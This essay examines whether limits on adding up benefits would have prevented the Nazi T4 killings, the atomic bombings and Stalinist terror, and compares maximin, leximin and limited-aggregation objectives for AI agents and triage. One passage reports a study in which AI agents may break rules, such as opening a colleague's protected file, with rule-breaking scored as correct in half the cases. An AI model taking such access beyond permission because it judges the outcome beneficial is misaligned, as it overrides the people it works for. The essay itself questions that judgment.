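Many people suspect that some of the worst crimes of the twentieth century began with a calculation about the greater good. If they are right, refusing to add up benefits could prevent killings. The Nazi killing of disabled people, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Stalinist and Maoist appeal to future generations allow a fair test, because the people responsible or their supporters left calculations or statements about the greater good. The cases differ greatly in other ways, and comparing them doesn't imply that they were equally wrong.

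Anyone who blames aggregation for a killing has to show that people killed because they had added up the benefits and harms, since a government can also do this afterward to defend what it did for other reasons. The critic also has to show that the total included the victims, because a utilitarian would count them too.

### The savings at Hartheim

In October 1939 the Nazi government began a programme, later known as T4, to kill adults with mental and physical disabilities. According to the DÖW, an Austrian archive of resistance and Nazi persecution, "experts" used questionnaires to choose the victims, and staff at six killing centres murdered more than 70,000 patients. At one of these centres, Hartheim castle near Linz, 18,269 people died.

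In 1945, American troops found a ledger in a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register* reproduces a page that lists the number of patients "disinfected" in each month of 1940, 35,224 in all. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Background & Overview of the Nazi Euthanasia (T-4) Program* gives a further 35,049 for the first eight months of 1941, from the accounting section of T4's head office. The total is 70,273, which Kammerhofer (2005) quotes in the full title of her chapter, *Die "Hartheimer Statistik"*.

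T4's statisticians also worked out how much money these deaths would save if each patient would otherwise have lived for ten more years. Their total matches a cost of 3.50 Reichsmarks per patient per day, in years of 360 days:

70,273 × 3.50 × 360 × 10 = 885,439,800 Reichsmarks

They valued the food saved at about 142 million Reichsmarks. The whole saving, including food, came to about 11 marks for each of Germany's roughly 80 million people over ten years, or just over one mark a year. This is very close to a pure sum of small benefits. The strongest-claim rule and limited aggregation would both rule out killing patients for it, since nobody's claim to an extra mark a year comes close to a patient's claim to stay alive.

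Those rules don't so easily reject another justification, that the killings freed hospital beds. Michael Straight, whom JewishGen quotes, wrote that the victims died partly because German hospitals needed beds for wounded soldiers. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, reports Ernst Klee's estimate that the killings had emptied 93,521 beds for other uses by the end of 1941. A soldier who would die without a bed has as much at stake as the patient who occupies it, and several soldiers could use the same bed in turn, so limited aggregation would count every soldier's claim. To condemn the killing in that case, we need a constraint against harming. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe stated one in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956), where she wrote that innocent people may be troublesome to look after, but that this does not justify the state in getting rid of them.

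The savings calculation is also a poor example of utilitarian reasoning. On the statisticians' own assumption, the killings destroyed 702,730 years of life and saved 1,260 marks for each of those years. A utilitarian would have to show that 1,260 marks did more good elsewhere than a year of a patient's life, even before considering the relatives' grief and the fear of every other patient. The statisticians gave no weight to the lost life, the grief or the fear. They used the number of patients killed only to multiply the savings, so every additional death increased the calculated benefit.

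Ignoring the victims' interests also makes it unnecessary to add up benefits. If a patient's life counts for nothing, saving one taxpayer a single mark is enough to outweigh it. Pairwise comparison would give the same answer, because the taxpayer would have the stronger claim. So a rule against adding up small benefits protects only people whose claims the agent already recognizes.

The savings were probably not the main motive. The statistics run to 1 September 1941, just after the programme had officially ended, so they can't have prompted the killings they describe. But the argument from cost was older. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a pamphlet in favour of destroying "life unworthy of life", in which Hoche complained about the expense of caring for such people. According to the DÖW, the staff at Hartheim later killed several hundred forced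 workers from eastern Europe who were no longer fit for work, which also suggests that the staff valued people by their labour.

Other evidence points to racial doctrine. Lifton lists a separate "special action" against Jews in institutions, and T4 killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work. An official who cared only about costs would have had no reason to kill those who could work. The killers probably had several motives, and most of them depended on the belief that their victims' lives didn't matter.

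### Stimson's defence of the atomic bomb

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Henry Stimson (1947), the American Secretary of War in 1945, acknowledged that the decision had killed over a hundred thousand Japanese and called it "our least abhorrent choice". Without the bombs, American forces planned to land on the southern island of Kyushu in November 1945 and on the main island in the spring of 1946. Stimson had heard that these operations might cause over a million American casualties, and he expected Japanese losses to be much larger. He thought a great enough shock would save many times as many lives, both American and Japanese, as it took. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* described his reasoning in 1947 as "a tally of debits and credits".

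This is a sum of grave harms prevented, so the usual limits on aggregation do little to stop it. Stimson's million casualties would have included wounded and missing people as well as the dead. If 30% of them had died, roughly the proportion at Okinawa, there would have been 300,000 American deaths. The bombing killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, according to The Japan Times' *Shouldn't talking, not killing, be the name of the game* (2006), and tens of thousands more in Nagasaki. If we count only deaths, everybody has the same amount at stake, so limited aggregation supports the bombing as readily as full aggregation does.

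Judging claims by each person's risk beforehand makes the result less certain. Stimson put the American force at about five million, so 300,000 deaths would mean an average risk of 6%. Hiroshima's roughly 350,000 residents faced a risk of about 40%. On the usual scale, each resident's claim has a strength of 40 and each serviceman's 6, so the strongest-claim rule would forbid the attack on Hiroshima. But 6 is more than a tenth of 40, so limited aggregation with a cutoff of one-tenth would count the servicemen's claims and approve the attack by 30 million points to 14 million.

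These figures leave out the Japanese whom an invasion would have killed, and counting them would strengthen Stimson's case. The figures also average the risk across all five million Americans, although an infantryman in the first wave would have faced a far greater risk than a clerk on a supply ship.

The result also depends on the casualty estimate, which historians have argued about for decades. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945) records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it "wrong to give any estimate in numbers", but said the first thirty days on Kyushu should bring no more casualties than the campaign on Luzon, in the Philippines. Admiral Leahy suggested applying the 35% casualty rate from Okinawa to the assault force, and Admiral King expected casualties to fall between those on Luzon and Okinawa.

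Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* cites historian Barton Bernstein for a lower estimate by military planners. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* describes a much higher one in a memo by former president Herbert Hoover.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | American losses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1945 | First 30 days on Kyushu | No more than 31,000 casualties |
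| Leahy's rate, June 1945 | 766,700 assault troops on Kyushu | About 268,000 casualties |
| Joint War Plans Committee, 1945 | A campaign of three landings | 46,000 deaths |
| Hoover's memo, May 1945 | A full invasion | 500,000 to 1 million deaths |
| Stimson, 1947 | Operations until late 1946 | Over 1 million casualties |

With 46,000 deaths, the average risk among five million servicemen falls to 0.92%, so under limited aggregation their claims are too weak to count against a 40% risk of death. If the attack saved only American lives, it would be unjustified even under full aggregation, because the risks total 14 million points for the people attacked and 4.6 million for the servicemen. The disputed estimate therefore affects the verdict more than the choice between full and limited aggregation does.

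Bernstein has called the claim that the atomic bombings saved half a million American lives a postwar myth. D. M. Giangreco disagrees, pointing to documents showing that Truman read Hoover's memo and ordered his advisers to analyse it, and says that none of the civilian advisers objected to the numbers. But Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reports that General George Lincoln, who assessed a Hoover memorandum for the Army, derided its estimate of 500,000. So the large figures probably predate 1947, but the government had no agreed estimate that anyone could have weighed against the bombing of Hiroshima.

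### Anscombe's two objections

In 1956, Anscombe opposed Oxford's decision to give Truman an honorary degree. She agreed that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, "given the conditions". But she objected to choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end, which she thought was always murder. Her opponents asked whether she would refuse to boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand was not enough. She named no number, because on her view none would make it permissible.

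Anscombe did not think that every act that kills innocent people is murder. She allowed attacks on munitions factories, carried out as carefully as possible, even if they were certain to kill some bystanders. Her objection therefore depends on what the attackers aimed at. According to Burr's summary of a meeting on 31 May 1945, Stimson's advisory committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Kuznick argues that planners deliberately aimed at the civilian part of Hiroshima. If the deaths of the people in those houses were part of the shock that was meant to end the war, the attack is a clear case of what Anscombe condemned.

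Her other objection is that the comparison with an invasion assumes the Allies had to obtain unconditional surrender. She called their insistence on it "the root of all evil". Leahy had made a similar point at the White House in June. He feared that the demand would make the Japanese desperate and increase casualties, and he didn't think it was necessary. Truman answered that he could not do anything at that time to change public opinion on the matter.

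A full comparison would have included an offer to let Japan keep its emperor, a longer blockade and the effect of a Soviet attack, though their outcomes are hard to know. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the historian Herbert Feis concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, even without the bomb, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. Herbert Bix, whom Burr cites, doubts that a promise about the emperor would have been enough. *Hiroshima at 60* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2005), citing J. Samuel Walker's survey of the literature, reports that Japan's leaders were not ready to surrender on 6 August.

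Waiting would also have killed people, since the blockade and the fire raids would have continued, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 90,000. Even so, anyone who decides by adding up lives should object that Stimson considered too few options, and that objection doesn't require any limit on aggregation.

### Whether Truman weighed anything

Stimson's article is weak evidence of why the government acted, since it appeared eighteen months after the bombings. According to the History News Network, officials commissioned it to quiet public concern about them, and McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it. Stimson did quote memoranda from 1945, so the fear of a long invasion with many deaths was real. But in his closing summary, he says his chief purpose was to win the war while losing as few as possible of the men in the armies he had helped to raise,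 so he was not counting everyone's lives equally.

Truman may not have weighed the alternatives at all. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, notes that it is unclear when Truman decided to use the bomb, and that the nearest thing to a presidential directive is an order from one general to another on 25 July. That day, Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children".

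Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, thinks Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, when Truman approved Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, he thought he was choosing to bomb a base instead of a city. He learned the truth on 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way, and he ordered a halt the day after that attack. He told his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

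If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not consider the civilians of Hiroshima until two days after the bomb fell, and he stopped the bombing once he began to think about them. Other historians read his diary less generously. Burr reports that some, including Bernstein and Richard Frank, allow that Truman may have deceived himself about the targets.

Revenge was also part of how people defended the bombings. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, quotes a letter in which Truman answered a critical clergyman by citing Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners, and said bombardment was the only language the Japanese seemed to understand. Many Americans apparently didn't need casualty estimates to be convinced. American Heritage reports that 85% told Gallup in August 1945 that they approved, well before Stimson published his estimate.

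### Eggs and omelettes

The appeal to future generations can justify far more killing than Stimson's tally, since it has no obvious upper limit. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained the reasoning in a short text written for a ceremony in 1994 (Berlin 2014). He argued that people who are convinced they know how to reach a perfect society must believe that "no price can be too high" for it. They will try to persuade those who resist, then pass laws against them, and finally use terror and slaughter. Berlin blamed this idea, more than fear, greed or tribal hatred, for the deaths under Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot.

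Some communists did reason this way. Lev Kopelev, who helped seize grain from Ukrainian peasants during the famine of 1932–33, later wrote that he had believed everything was permissible for the universal triumph of communism, including the destruction of millions of people. Because he was confessing, his memoir is fairly good evidence of what he had thought at the time. In Moscow in November 1957, Mao told other communist leaders that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would eventually recover. He was showing that he did not fear American weapons, not ordering anyone's death, but he was clearly treating people as replaceable.

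This reasoning adds up benefits in the same way as arguments from small chances, except that the believers were sure of success. A rule that discounts each future person's claim by its probability would not have restrained them, because they would have set the probability close to one.

Whether limited aggregation would have helped depends on what the perpetrators thought each future person would gain. A little more comfort would not count against the lives of people in the present, but freedom from famine and war would, and billions of future people would have a claim to it. Sacrificing people would be harder to justify under the strongest-claim rule, but someone who believed that capitalism was about to cause another world war could argue that the war's victims had just as much to lose as the people being sacrificed.

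Berlin thought that liberty, equality, security and justice conflict, and that we therefore have to "weigh and measure, bargain, compromise". He objected to treating a goal as so valuable that no cost could matter next to it. With such a goal, nobody needs to count the dead, because any number of deaths would seem justified. Berlin wrote that the omelette never appears and that the idealists eventually forget it and "just go on breaking eggs". A utilitarian who put a finite value on the future and was honest about the odds could agree with nearly all of this.

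Berlin's explanation is too simple as history, and he admitted that he was not a historian. The Soviet secret police launched one of the largest operations of Stalin's terror in July 1937 with Order No. 00447, which gave each region a quota of people to shoot, more than 70,000 in all. The order described them as former kulaks (better-off peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements", and called for working people to be defended against them. It justified the shootings by a present threat and relied very little on the happiness of later generations. The secret police, like the statisticians at Hartheim, counted victims as a measure of success, and regional officials asked for higher quotas.

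### Research on the causes of mass killing

Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions* (2004), argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of leaders who see it as the best available way to achieve their most important goals, often after less violent methods have failed. He also argues that widespread hatred or dehumanisation among the public explains much less than people tend to think. These leaders calculate what will serve their own goals, such as holding power, collectivising farms or defeating guerrillas, rather than adding up everyone's well-being. The fact that mass killing is calculated therefore doesn't by itself show that adding up benefits drove it, since someone can weigh consequences very carefully while giving the victims no weight.

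Jonathan Glover, in *Humanity* (1999), is more interested in what normally stops people from committing atrocities. He believes that sympathy, respect for other people's dignity and a sense of one's own moral identity restrain most of us, and that atrocities become possible when something weakens these restraints. Distance, humiliation, divided responsibility and belief in a utopia can all weaken them. He sees Hiroshima partly as the end of a gradual slide, in which the blockade of Germany in the First World War made it easier to accept the bombing of cities in the Second, and that bombing made it easier to accept the atomic bomb. Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing after Nagasaki fits this account quite well, if Wellerstein has described it correctly.

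Jonathan Leader Maynard, in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), studies Stalinist repression and the Allied bombing of cities, among other cases. He argues that the ideas behind mass killing are mostly extreme versions of ordinary thinking about security. Perpetrators portray their victims as dangerous or guilty, deny having anything in common with them, praise the killers' toughness, and insist that there is no alternative. They also appeal to a better future, but this is seldom the most important justification.

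If fear of threats drove atrocities more than hope for utopia did, limits on aggregation will often fail to prevent them. Someone who believes that a group is plotting to kill his family thinks he is preventing grave harms, and every rule except numbers scepticism lets him count those harms. He may also think the constraint against harming doesn't apply, because most people think it is permissible to kill an attacker. His mistake is factual. The peasants, priests and former prisoners whom Stalin's police shot in 1937 were not about to attack anybody, and no rule about how to combine claims could have corrected the belief that they were.

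Obedience explains less of the T4 killings than it may seem to. A commentator quoted by JewishGen insists that the psychiatrists "did not have to have an order". Hitler's authorization allowed doctors to kill, and many took part willingly. Willing participants still have to justify their actions to themselves and their colleagues, and calculations of the benefits could matter here even when the leaders had other motives. Leader Maynard stresses that an ideology can help to produce killing even when many participants don't sincerely believe it, because they learn from it what others will accept. A clerk with no strong feelings about racial doctrine could still have seen a saving of 885 million marks as a respectable reason to keep processing questionnaires.

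## Maximin, leximin and strongest-claim rules as objectives for artificial agents

Engineers usually train an artificial agent to maximize a number, called its objective. If that number is everyone's total welfare, an agent that could either save a dying person or cure enough headaches would cure the headaches. A different objective might prevent this, and programmers can write most of the rules philosophers have proposed as formulas.

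### Five rules as formulas

Let uᵢ(x) be person i's welfare under option x, on a scale that means the same for everybody. The two simplest objectives are:

sum: choose the x with the largest Σ uᵢ(x)

maximin: choose the x with the largest minᵢ uᵢ(x)

Maximin compares only the worst-off person in each option, so it can easily end in a tie. Leximin breaks ties with a sorting procedure:

1. List the welfare levels in each option from lowest to highest.
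2. Compare the lowest levels, and choose the option where that level is higher.
3. If they are equal, compare the next lowest, and continue until one option wins or the lists run out.

The sum, maximin and leximin all depend on how well off people end up. The strongest-claim rule depends on how much they stand to lose, so as an objective it selects the option with the smallest greatest loss. When an agent chooses between x and y, person i's loss from x is

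Lᵢ(x) = max(uᵢ(x), uᵢ(y)) − uᵢ(x)

and the agent picks the option with the smaller maxᵢ Lᵢ. Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation, adds up losses but leaves out any that are too small next to the largest loss on the other side. Here the cutoff is one-tenth, and a claim is exactly as strong as the loss is large, with no extra weight for people who are badly off.

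Each row of this table offers the agent a change from one set of welfare levels to another:

| Change | Sum | Maximin | Leximin | Smallest greatest loss | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 90) to (10.5, 11) | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| One person from 10 to 40, a hundred from 90 to 89 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One person from 10 to 50, three from 90 to 60 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
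| (10, 20, 90) to (10, 25, 70) | Refuse | Tie | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the two people in the top row are Ruth, who has 10, and Carl, who has 90. Leximin requires taking 79 from Carl to give Ruth 0.5, which leaves him at 11, still slightly better off than Ruth. The size of his loss doesn't matter under this rule, and a million people in his position would each have to lose as much. So an objective that protects the worst-off person doesn't necessarily protect individuals from sacrifice.

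The smallest-greatest-loss rule forbids taking 79 from Carl to spare Ruth a loss of 0.5, because his loss would be far larger than hers. According to Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Thomas Nagel and Scanlon proposed comparing complaints in this way partly to avoid leximin's extreme priority for the worst-off. But the rule protects Carl only while nobody else has more at stake. It would require taking 79 from him if that gave Ruth 80. None of the five objectives includes a constraint against harming, so they all treat taking something from Carl the same as failing to give it to him.

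### Between the sum and the minimum

A designer might hope for a compromise between the sum and maximin. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of formulas, due to the economist Hervé Moulin, in which a number α sets how strongly the objective favours equality. In its usual form, the agent maximizes

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

or Σ log uᵢ when α is 1. At α = 0 this is the sum. At α = 1 it selects the same option as multiplying everyone's welfare together, which economists call the Nash product after John Nash's work on bargaining. As α grows without limit, the worst-off person comes to decide everything.

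We can test the family on two changes from the table. One raises a person from 10 to 40 and lowers some number of people at 90 by one unit each. The other ruins Carl.

| α | People losing one unit who outweigh the gain of 30 | Take 79 from Carl to give Ruth 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 31 | No |
| 1 (Nash product) | 125 | No |
| 2 | 601 | No |
| 11 | About 30 billion | Yes |
| No limit (maximin) | No number is enough | Yes |

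At any finite α, enough small losses still outweigh the large gain. Raising α increases the number of losses needed, but eventually the objective would take nearly everything from Carl for Ruth's half a unit. At α = 11, it would do this and would still leave one person at 10 to spare 30 billion people a unit each.

### The two tyrannies

Other formulas have much the same problem. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, assume that tiny gains to many well-off people can't justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. They add replication invariance, the condition that copying everyone the same number of times in both options doesn't change which option is better. Given some standard assumptions, anyone who accepts both conditions must accept maximin, and so must accept large losses for any number of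 well-off people in return for a tiny gain to the worst-off.

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate a version of the proof with 500 people:

1. A hundred people start at 0, and 400 start at 200.
2. Raising one of the hundred to 3 costs each of the 400 one unit. Suppose this is an improvement, however many people lose a unit.
3. After a hundred such improvements, the poor have 3 each and the others have 100.
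4. Now take just five people, one with 3 and four with 100. Suppose it would be better for the one to have 0 and the four to have 200, since four people would gain a great deal and one would lose very little.
5. A hundred copies of these five people make up the 500. By replication invariance, the starting point was therefore better than the result of a hundred improvements.

An agent that followed the smallest-greatest-loss rule would go round this circle. It would accept each of the hundred steps, because one person's loss of 3 is greater than anyone's loss of 1. If it were then offered the starting point, it would go back, because a loss of 100 is greater than a loss of 3. If all 101 distributions were available at once, each would be worse than another under the rule, and the agent would have no acceptable choice.

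A programmer can remove the circle by measuring each person's loss against the best that person could get from any available option. With all 101 distributions available, the agent would then take two units from each of the 400, raise two of the poor to 3, and stop. But its choice between two distributions could depend on which others were available. Critics find the same fault in limited aggregation.

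Another option is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe the geometric Gini, an objective that gives the best-off person's welfare a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, then 4, 8 and so on. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. So an agent using it would choose the unequal outcome if it handled one couple at a time, but the equal one if it handled two identical couples together. This is awkward for software, because engineers often change how many cases a program handles at once.

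Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, examines what else this way out requires. The paper proves that no transitive ranking can meet three conditions together: large gains for at least some fixed number of people, say a hundred, outweigh one person's small loss; the worst-off are protected from a sum of small benefits; and a change that benefits everyone counts as an improvement. A ranking can meet all three if the first condition uses a fixed *share* of the population instead of a fixed number. With a share of 10%, a hundred people would be enough in a town of a thousand, but a city of a million would need 100,000. It is hard to see why a hundred people's large gains should matter less because the population is larger.

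### Training on the least satisfied group

Researchers have used maximin to train language models. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Engineers fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that a single reward model averages the preferences of everyone who supplied data. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the data and prefers an answer with probability p(u), the reward model learns the probability Σ η(u) p(u). In one test, two groups of simulated users had different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority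 and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

Their alternative objective is

maximize over π: minᵤ Fᵤ(π) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the language model in training, and Fᵤ(π) is the average reward that its answers earn from group u's own reward model. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The training works like this:

1. Choose a number of groups and set up a reward model for each.
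2. Assign every user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own users, and repeat the assignment until the groups settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward, and train the language model for one round on that group's reward.
5. Repeat the last step, since a different group may now have the lowest reward.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the data came from a group that wanted positive text and 20% from a group that wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-2, an early language model, write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Maximin RLHF made it write reviews that were both positive and short.

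Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and used GPT-4 to simulate the users and judge the answers. On one dataset, the maximin model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, with ten users from one group for each user from the other, scored 55% and 45%. The majority therefore did no worse under maximin. But a review can be both positive and short, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a gain for one group is a serious loss for another.

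The method also averages within each group. Suppose that in a group of forty, a new way of answering would benefit thirty-nine members by one unit each, while the remaining member would lose thirty units. The group's average would rise by 0.225 because the thirty-nine small benefits together outweigh the one large loss, so the objective would count the change as an improvement for the group. Making every person a separate group would prevent this, but a reward model fitted to one person's few comparisons would probably be unreliable.

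### Objectives based on agreement

Some later proposals take their objective from contractualism. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as strategies for agents with limited computing power, and give this formula for contractualism:

minᵥ Σₜ γᵗ Uᵥ(s(t)), for t from 0 to H

Uᵥ(s(t)) is the welfare of person or group v at time t, H is how far ahead the agent looks, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future welfare. The agent adds up each party's discounted welfare over time and maximizes the lowest total.

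Kanwal and colleagues connect the formula with Scanlon's idea of the strongest reasonable objection, but the formula is maximin. It compares how well off people end up, whereas Scanlon compares their objections, which depend largely on how much they would lose. Over a single time step, the formula would require ruining Carl to give Ruth half a unit. A formula closer to Scanlon's theory would minimize the greatest loss. Kanwal and colleagues do call their versions of the theories caricatures. They also measure every strategy's mistakes against an ideal defined as a sum of welfare.

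They also show how simplifying a situation can harm someone. In their example, a moderator deals with two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. The best long-run policy is to punish only the extremists. If the moderator saves effort by representing the extremists and the connector as a single unit, it has to treat all three alike and can no longer punish only the extremists. Taking a minimum over groups can't protect an innocent person whom the agent doesn't represent separately.

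Other researchers use the Nash product to represent agreement. Moore and colleagues asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, an unequal proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while an equal proposal would cut it by $51 for everyone. The equal proposal has the larger Nash product (132,651 to 10,201) despite its smaller sum (153 to 203).

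When the two formulas disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product when participants saw only numbers, and 67% to 76% did when they also saw charts. No more than 18% matched the sum in any version. Participants also preferred the product to the maximin choice. This is good evidence that people dislike very unequal compromises, but every group gained something from every proposal, so participants never had to approve a sacrifice.

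Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, build on the product. They measure each person's gain Δuᵢ from a baseline in which nobody cooperates. Because working out an ideal agreement is expensive, the agent first chooses a method of reasoning m, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, which leads to an arrangement x(m). It picks the method that maximizes

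E[ Π Δuᵢ(x(m)) − C(m, x(m)) ]

where Π multiplies everyone's gains, C is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value.

To test this, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a common rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Language models told to follow rules used little computation but often failed in that half. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation, and models that first chose a method fell in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, assuming that an ideal negotiation gives the right result. A simulated negotiation is also a weak safeguard for the colleague, who hasn't agreed to anything.

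How well the product protects people depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what everyone has now, an agreement that benefits all parties can't take anything from Carl, but it also can't take one unit from each of a hundred well-off people to raise someone from 10 to 40. Above the baseline, maximizing the product still aggregates benefits, because it is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms.

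### Sums that nobody chose

Developers may also build aggregation into a system without deciding to. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish combining the moral considerations in a case from combining people's opinions about what to do. Because people disagree about morality, developers often collect opinions, hoping to avoid taking sides. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice, "often opaquely", into the developers' decisions about whose opinions to collect and how to combine them.

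RLHF illustrates their point. Suppose ninety people slightly prefer one of two answers, and that answer would seriously harm ten others. If each person compares the answers once, the data contain ninety votes against ten and no record of how much anyone stands to lose. A reward model trained on these votes will favour the majority's answer, although no one involved has argued that ninety small benefits should outweigh ten serious harms.

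Even Baum and Slavkovik's own definition of a function that combines moral values favours some theories over others. One of its four minimal conditions is that adding a positive value must always raise the result. Maximin fails this condition, because the minimum of 10 and 90 is still 10 when we add a third person at 50. ARC would fail it too if we treated each claim as a value, since a headache adds nothing when the competing claim is a death. A developer who adopted these conditions as a neutral starting point would rule out both rules before considering the arguments for them.

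### Measurement errors and thresholds

All these objectives assume that the agent can compare different people's welfare, but in different ways. Maximin and leximin depend on who is worse off. If we subtract 85 from every number on Carl's scale, the change from (10, 90) to (10.5, 11) becomes a change from (10, 5) to (10.5, −74), so both rules now forbid it. The sum, the smallest-greatest-loss rule and ARC depend only on gains and losses, so the subtraction doesn't affect their results. But they require a common unit. If we multiply Ruth's scale by 200, her gain becomes 100, and all three favor the change despite Carl's loss of 79.

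This causes a difficulty for maximin training. Reward models like those Chakraborty and colleagues use predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward and therefore whom the training helps. People's comparisons can't determine the right zero point for each group's scale, so the designers have to choose it.

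The Nash product avoids the problem of units, because multiplying one person's gains by 200 multiplies every option's score by 200 and doesn't change how the options rank. This no longer holds when Levine and colleagues subtract a penalty for reasoning, since the penalty doesn't grow with the score.

Small errors in an agent's welfare estimates can also have very large effects. Under leximin, the agent takes 79 units of welfare from Carl because doing so appears to raise Ruth's from 10 to 10.5. If its estimates are accurate only to within one unit, Carl may lose nearly everything for a benefit that doesn't exist. ARC has a similar problem near its cutoff, where a slightly lower estimate can make a million people's claims count for nothing. An agent that updated its estimates every day might reverse its policy over a difference too small for anyone to notice.

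Engineers often replace a sudden jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. For ARC, they could multiply each claim by

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(q − 0.1)))

where q is the claim's strength divided by that of the strongest competing claim. Claims well above the cutoff keep almost all their weight, and claims well below it lose almost all of theirs. But this curve never reaches zero. A headache with a strength of 0.001 would keep about 1/22,000 of its weight against a death, so roughly 2.2 billion headaches would be enough to outweigh the death. To prevent this, the weight has to fall all the way to zero, as it does in Walen's version of limited aggregation.

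## What ignoring numbers costs, from triage to extinction

Doctors and health officials who share out scarce treatment have to consider how many people it will help. A surgeon may have time for one long operation or ten short ones, and the money for one expensive drug could pay for hundreds of cheaper treatments. Someone who ignores the numbers may let many people die to help one. This is most obvious after a bombing or an earthquake, when medics have more badly injured patients than they can treat.

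### How triage sorts the injured

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need help. According to *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, medics do this so that limited time, staff and equipment "produce the greatest overall survival". One method, called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), has four categories. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, illustrate them with cases from training materials:

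| Category | Condition | Example | What medics do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (green) | Unlikely to get worse for days | A drunk man of 21 with a deformed arm, shouting that it hurts | Send him away from the other victims |
| Delayed (yellow) | Serious, but unlikely to get much worse for several hours | A 19-year-old with a deformed ankle who can talk but not walk | Wait until they have helped the red patients |
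| Immediate (red) | Needs care within an hour to survive | A man of 44 bleeding from the neck who doesn't follow simple commands | Treat him first |
| Expectant (black) | Unlikely to survive | A man of 42 who has stopped breathing | Give only pain relief and palliative care |

Medics who use the black category pass over some of the people who are worst off. A medic who followed maximin would keep working on the man who has stopped breathing as long as she could help him even slightly, while the man with the neck wound bled to death.

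The strongest-claim rule doesn't have this problem, because a claim's strength depends on how much good the help would do. Suppose treatment would raise the first man's chance of survival from 0% to 5% and the second man's from 10% to 90%. On the scale where a death counts as 100, their claims are 5 and 80, so the medic treats the second man, who has the neck wound.

A medic using START puts each patient in a category separately and never adds patients up. The numbers matter to whoever designs the categories, since giving up on a patient with a 5% chance of survival makes sense only because the same time and equipment will do more good for others.

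For the same reason, treating a patient as more urgent than he is can lead to deaths. *Management of mass casualty incidents* warns that such a patient uses up resources that others need more. Ambulance, police and fire crews made this mistake with 13% of simulated casualties when they practised with *The Ten Second Triage Tool*. They put about 80% in the right category and rated 6% as not urgent enough.

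### One long operation or ten short ones

The strongest-claim rule fails when one patient needs far more of a resource than the others do. Suppose eleven people will die unless a surgeon operates on them in the next two hours. One, Nora, needs the full two hours and would recover completely, so her claim has a strength of 100. The other ten need only twelve minutes each but would be left with a slight limp, so their claims each have a strength of 98. Under the strongest-claim rule, the surgeon operates on Nora and the other ten die. Under full or limited aggregation, she saves the ten, because their claims add up to 980 and Nora's is 100.

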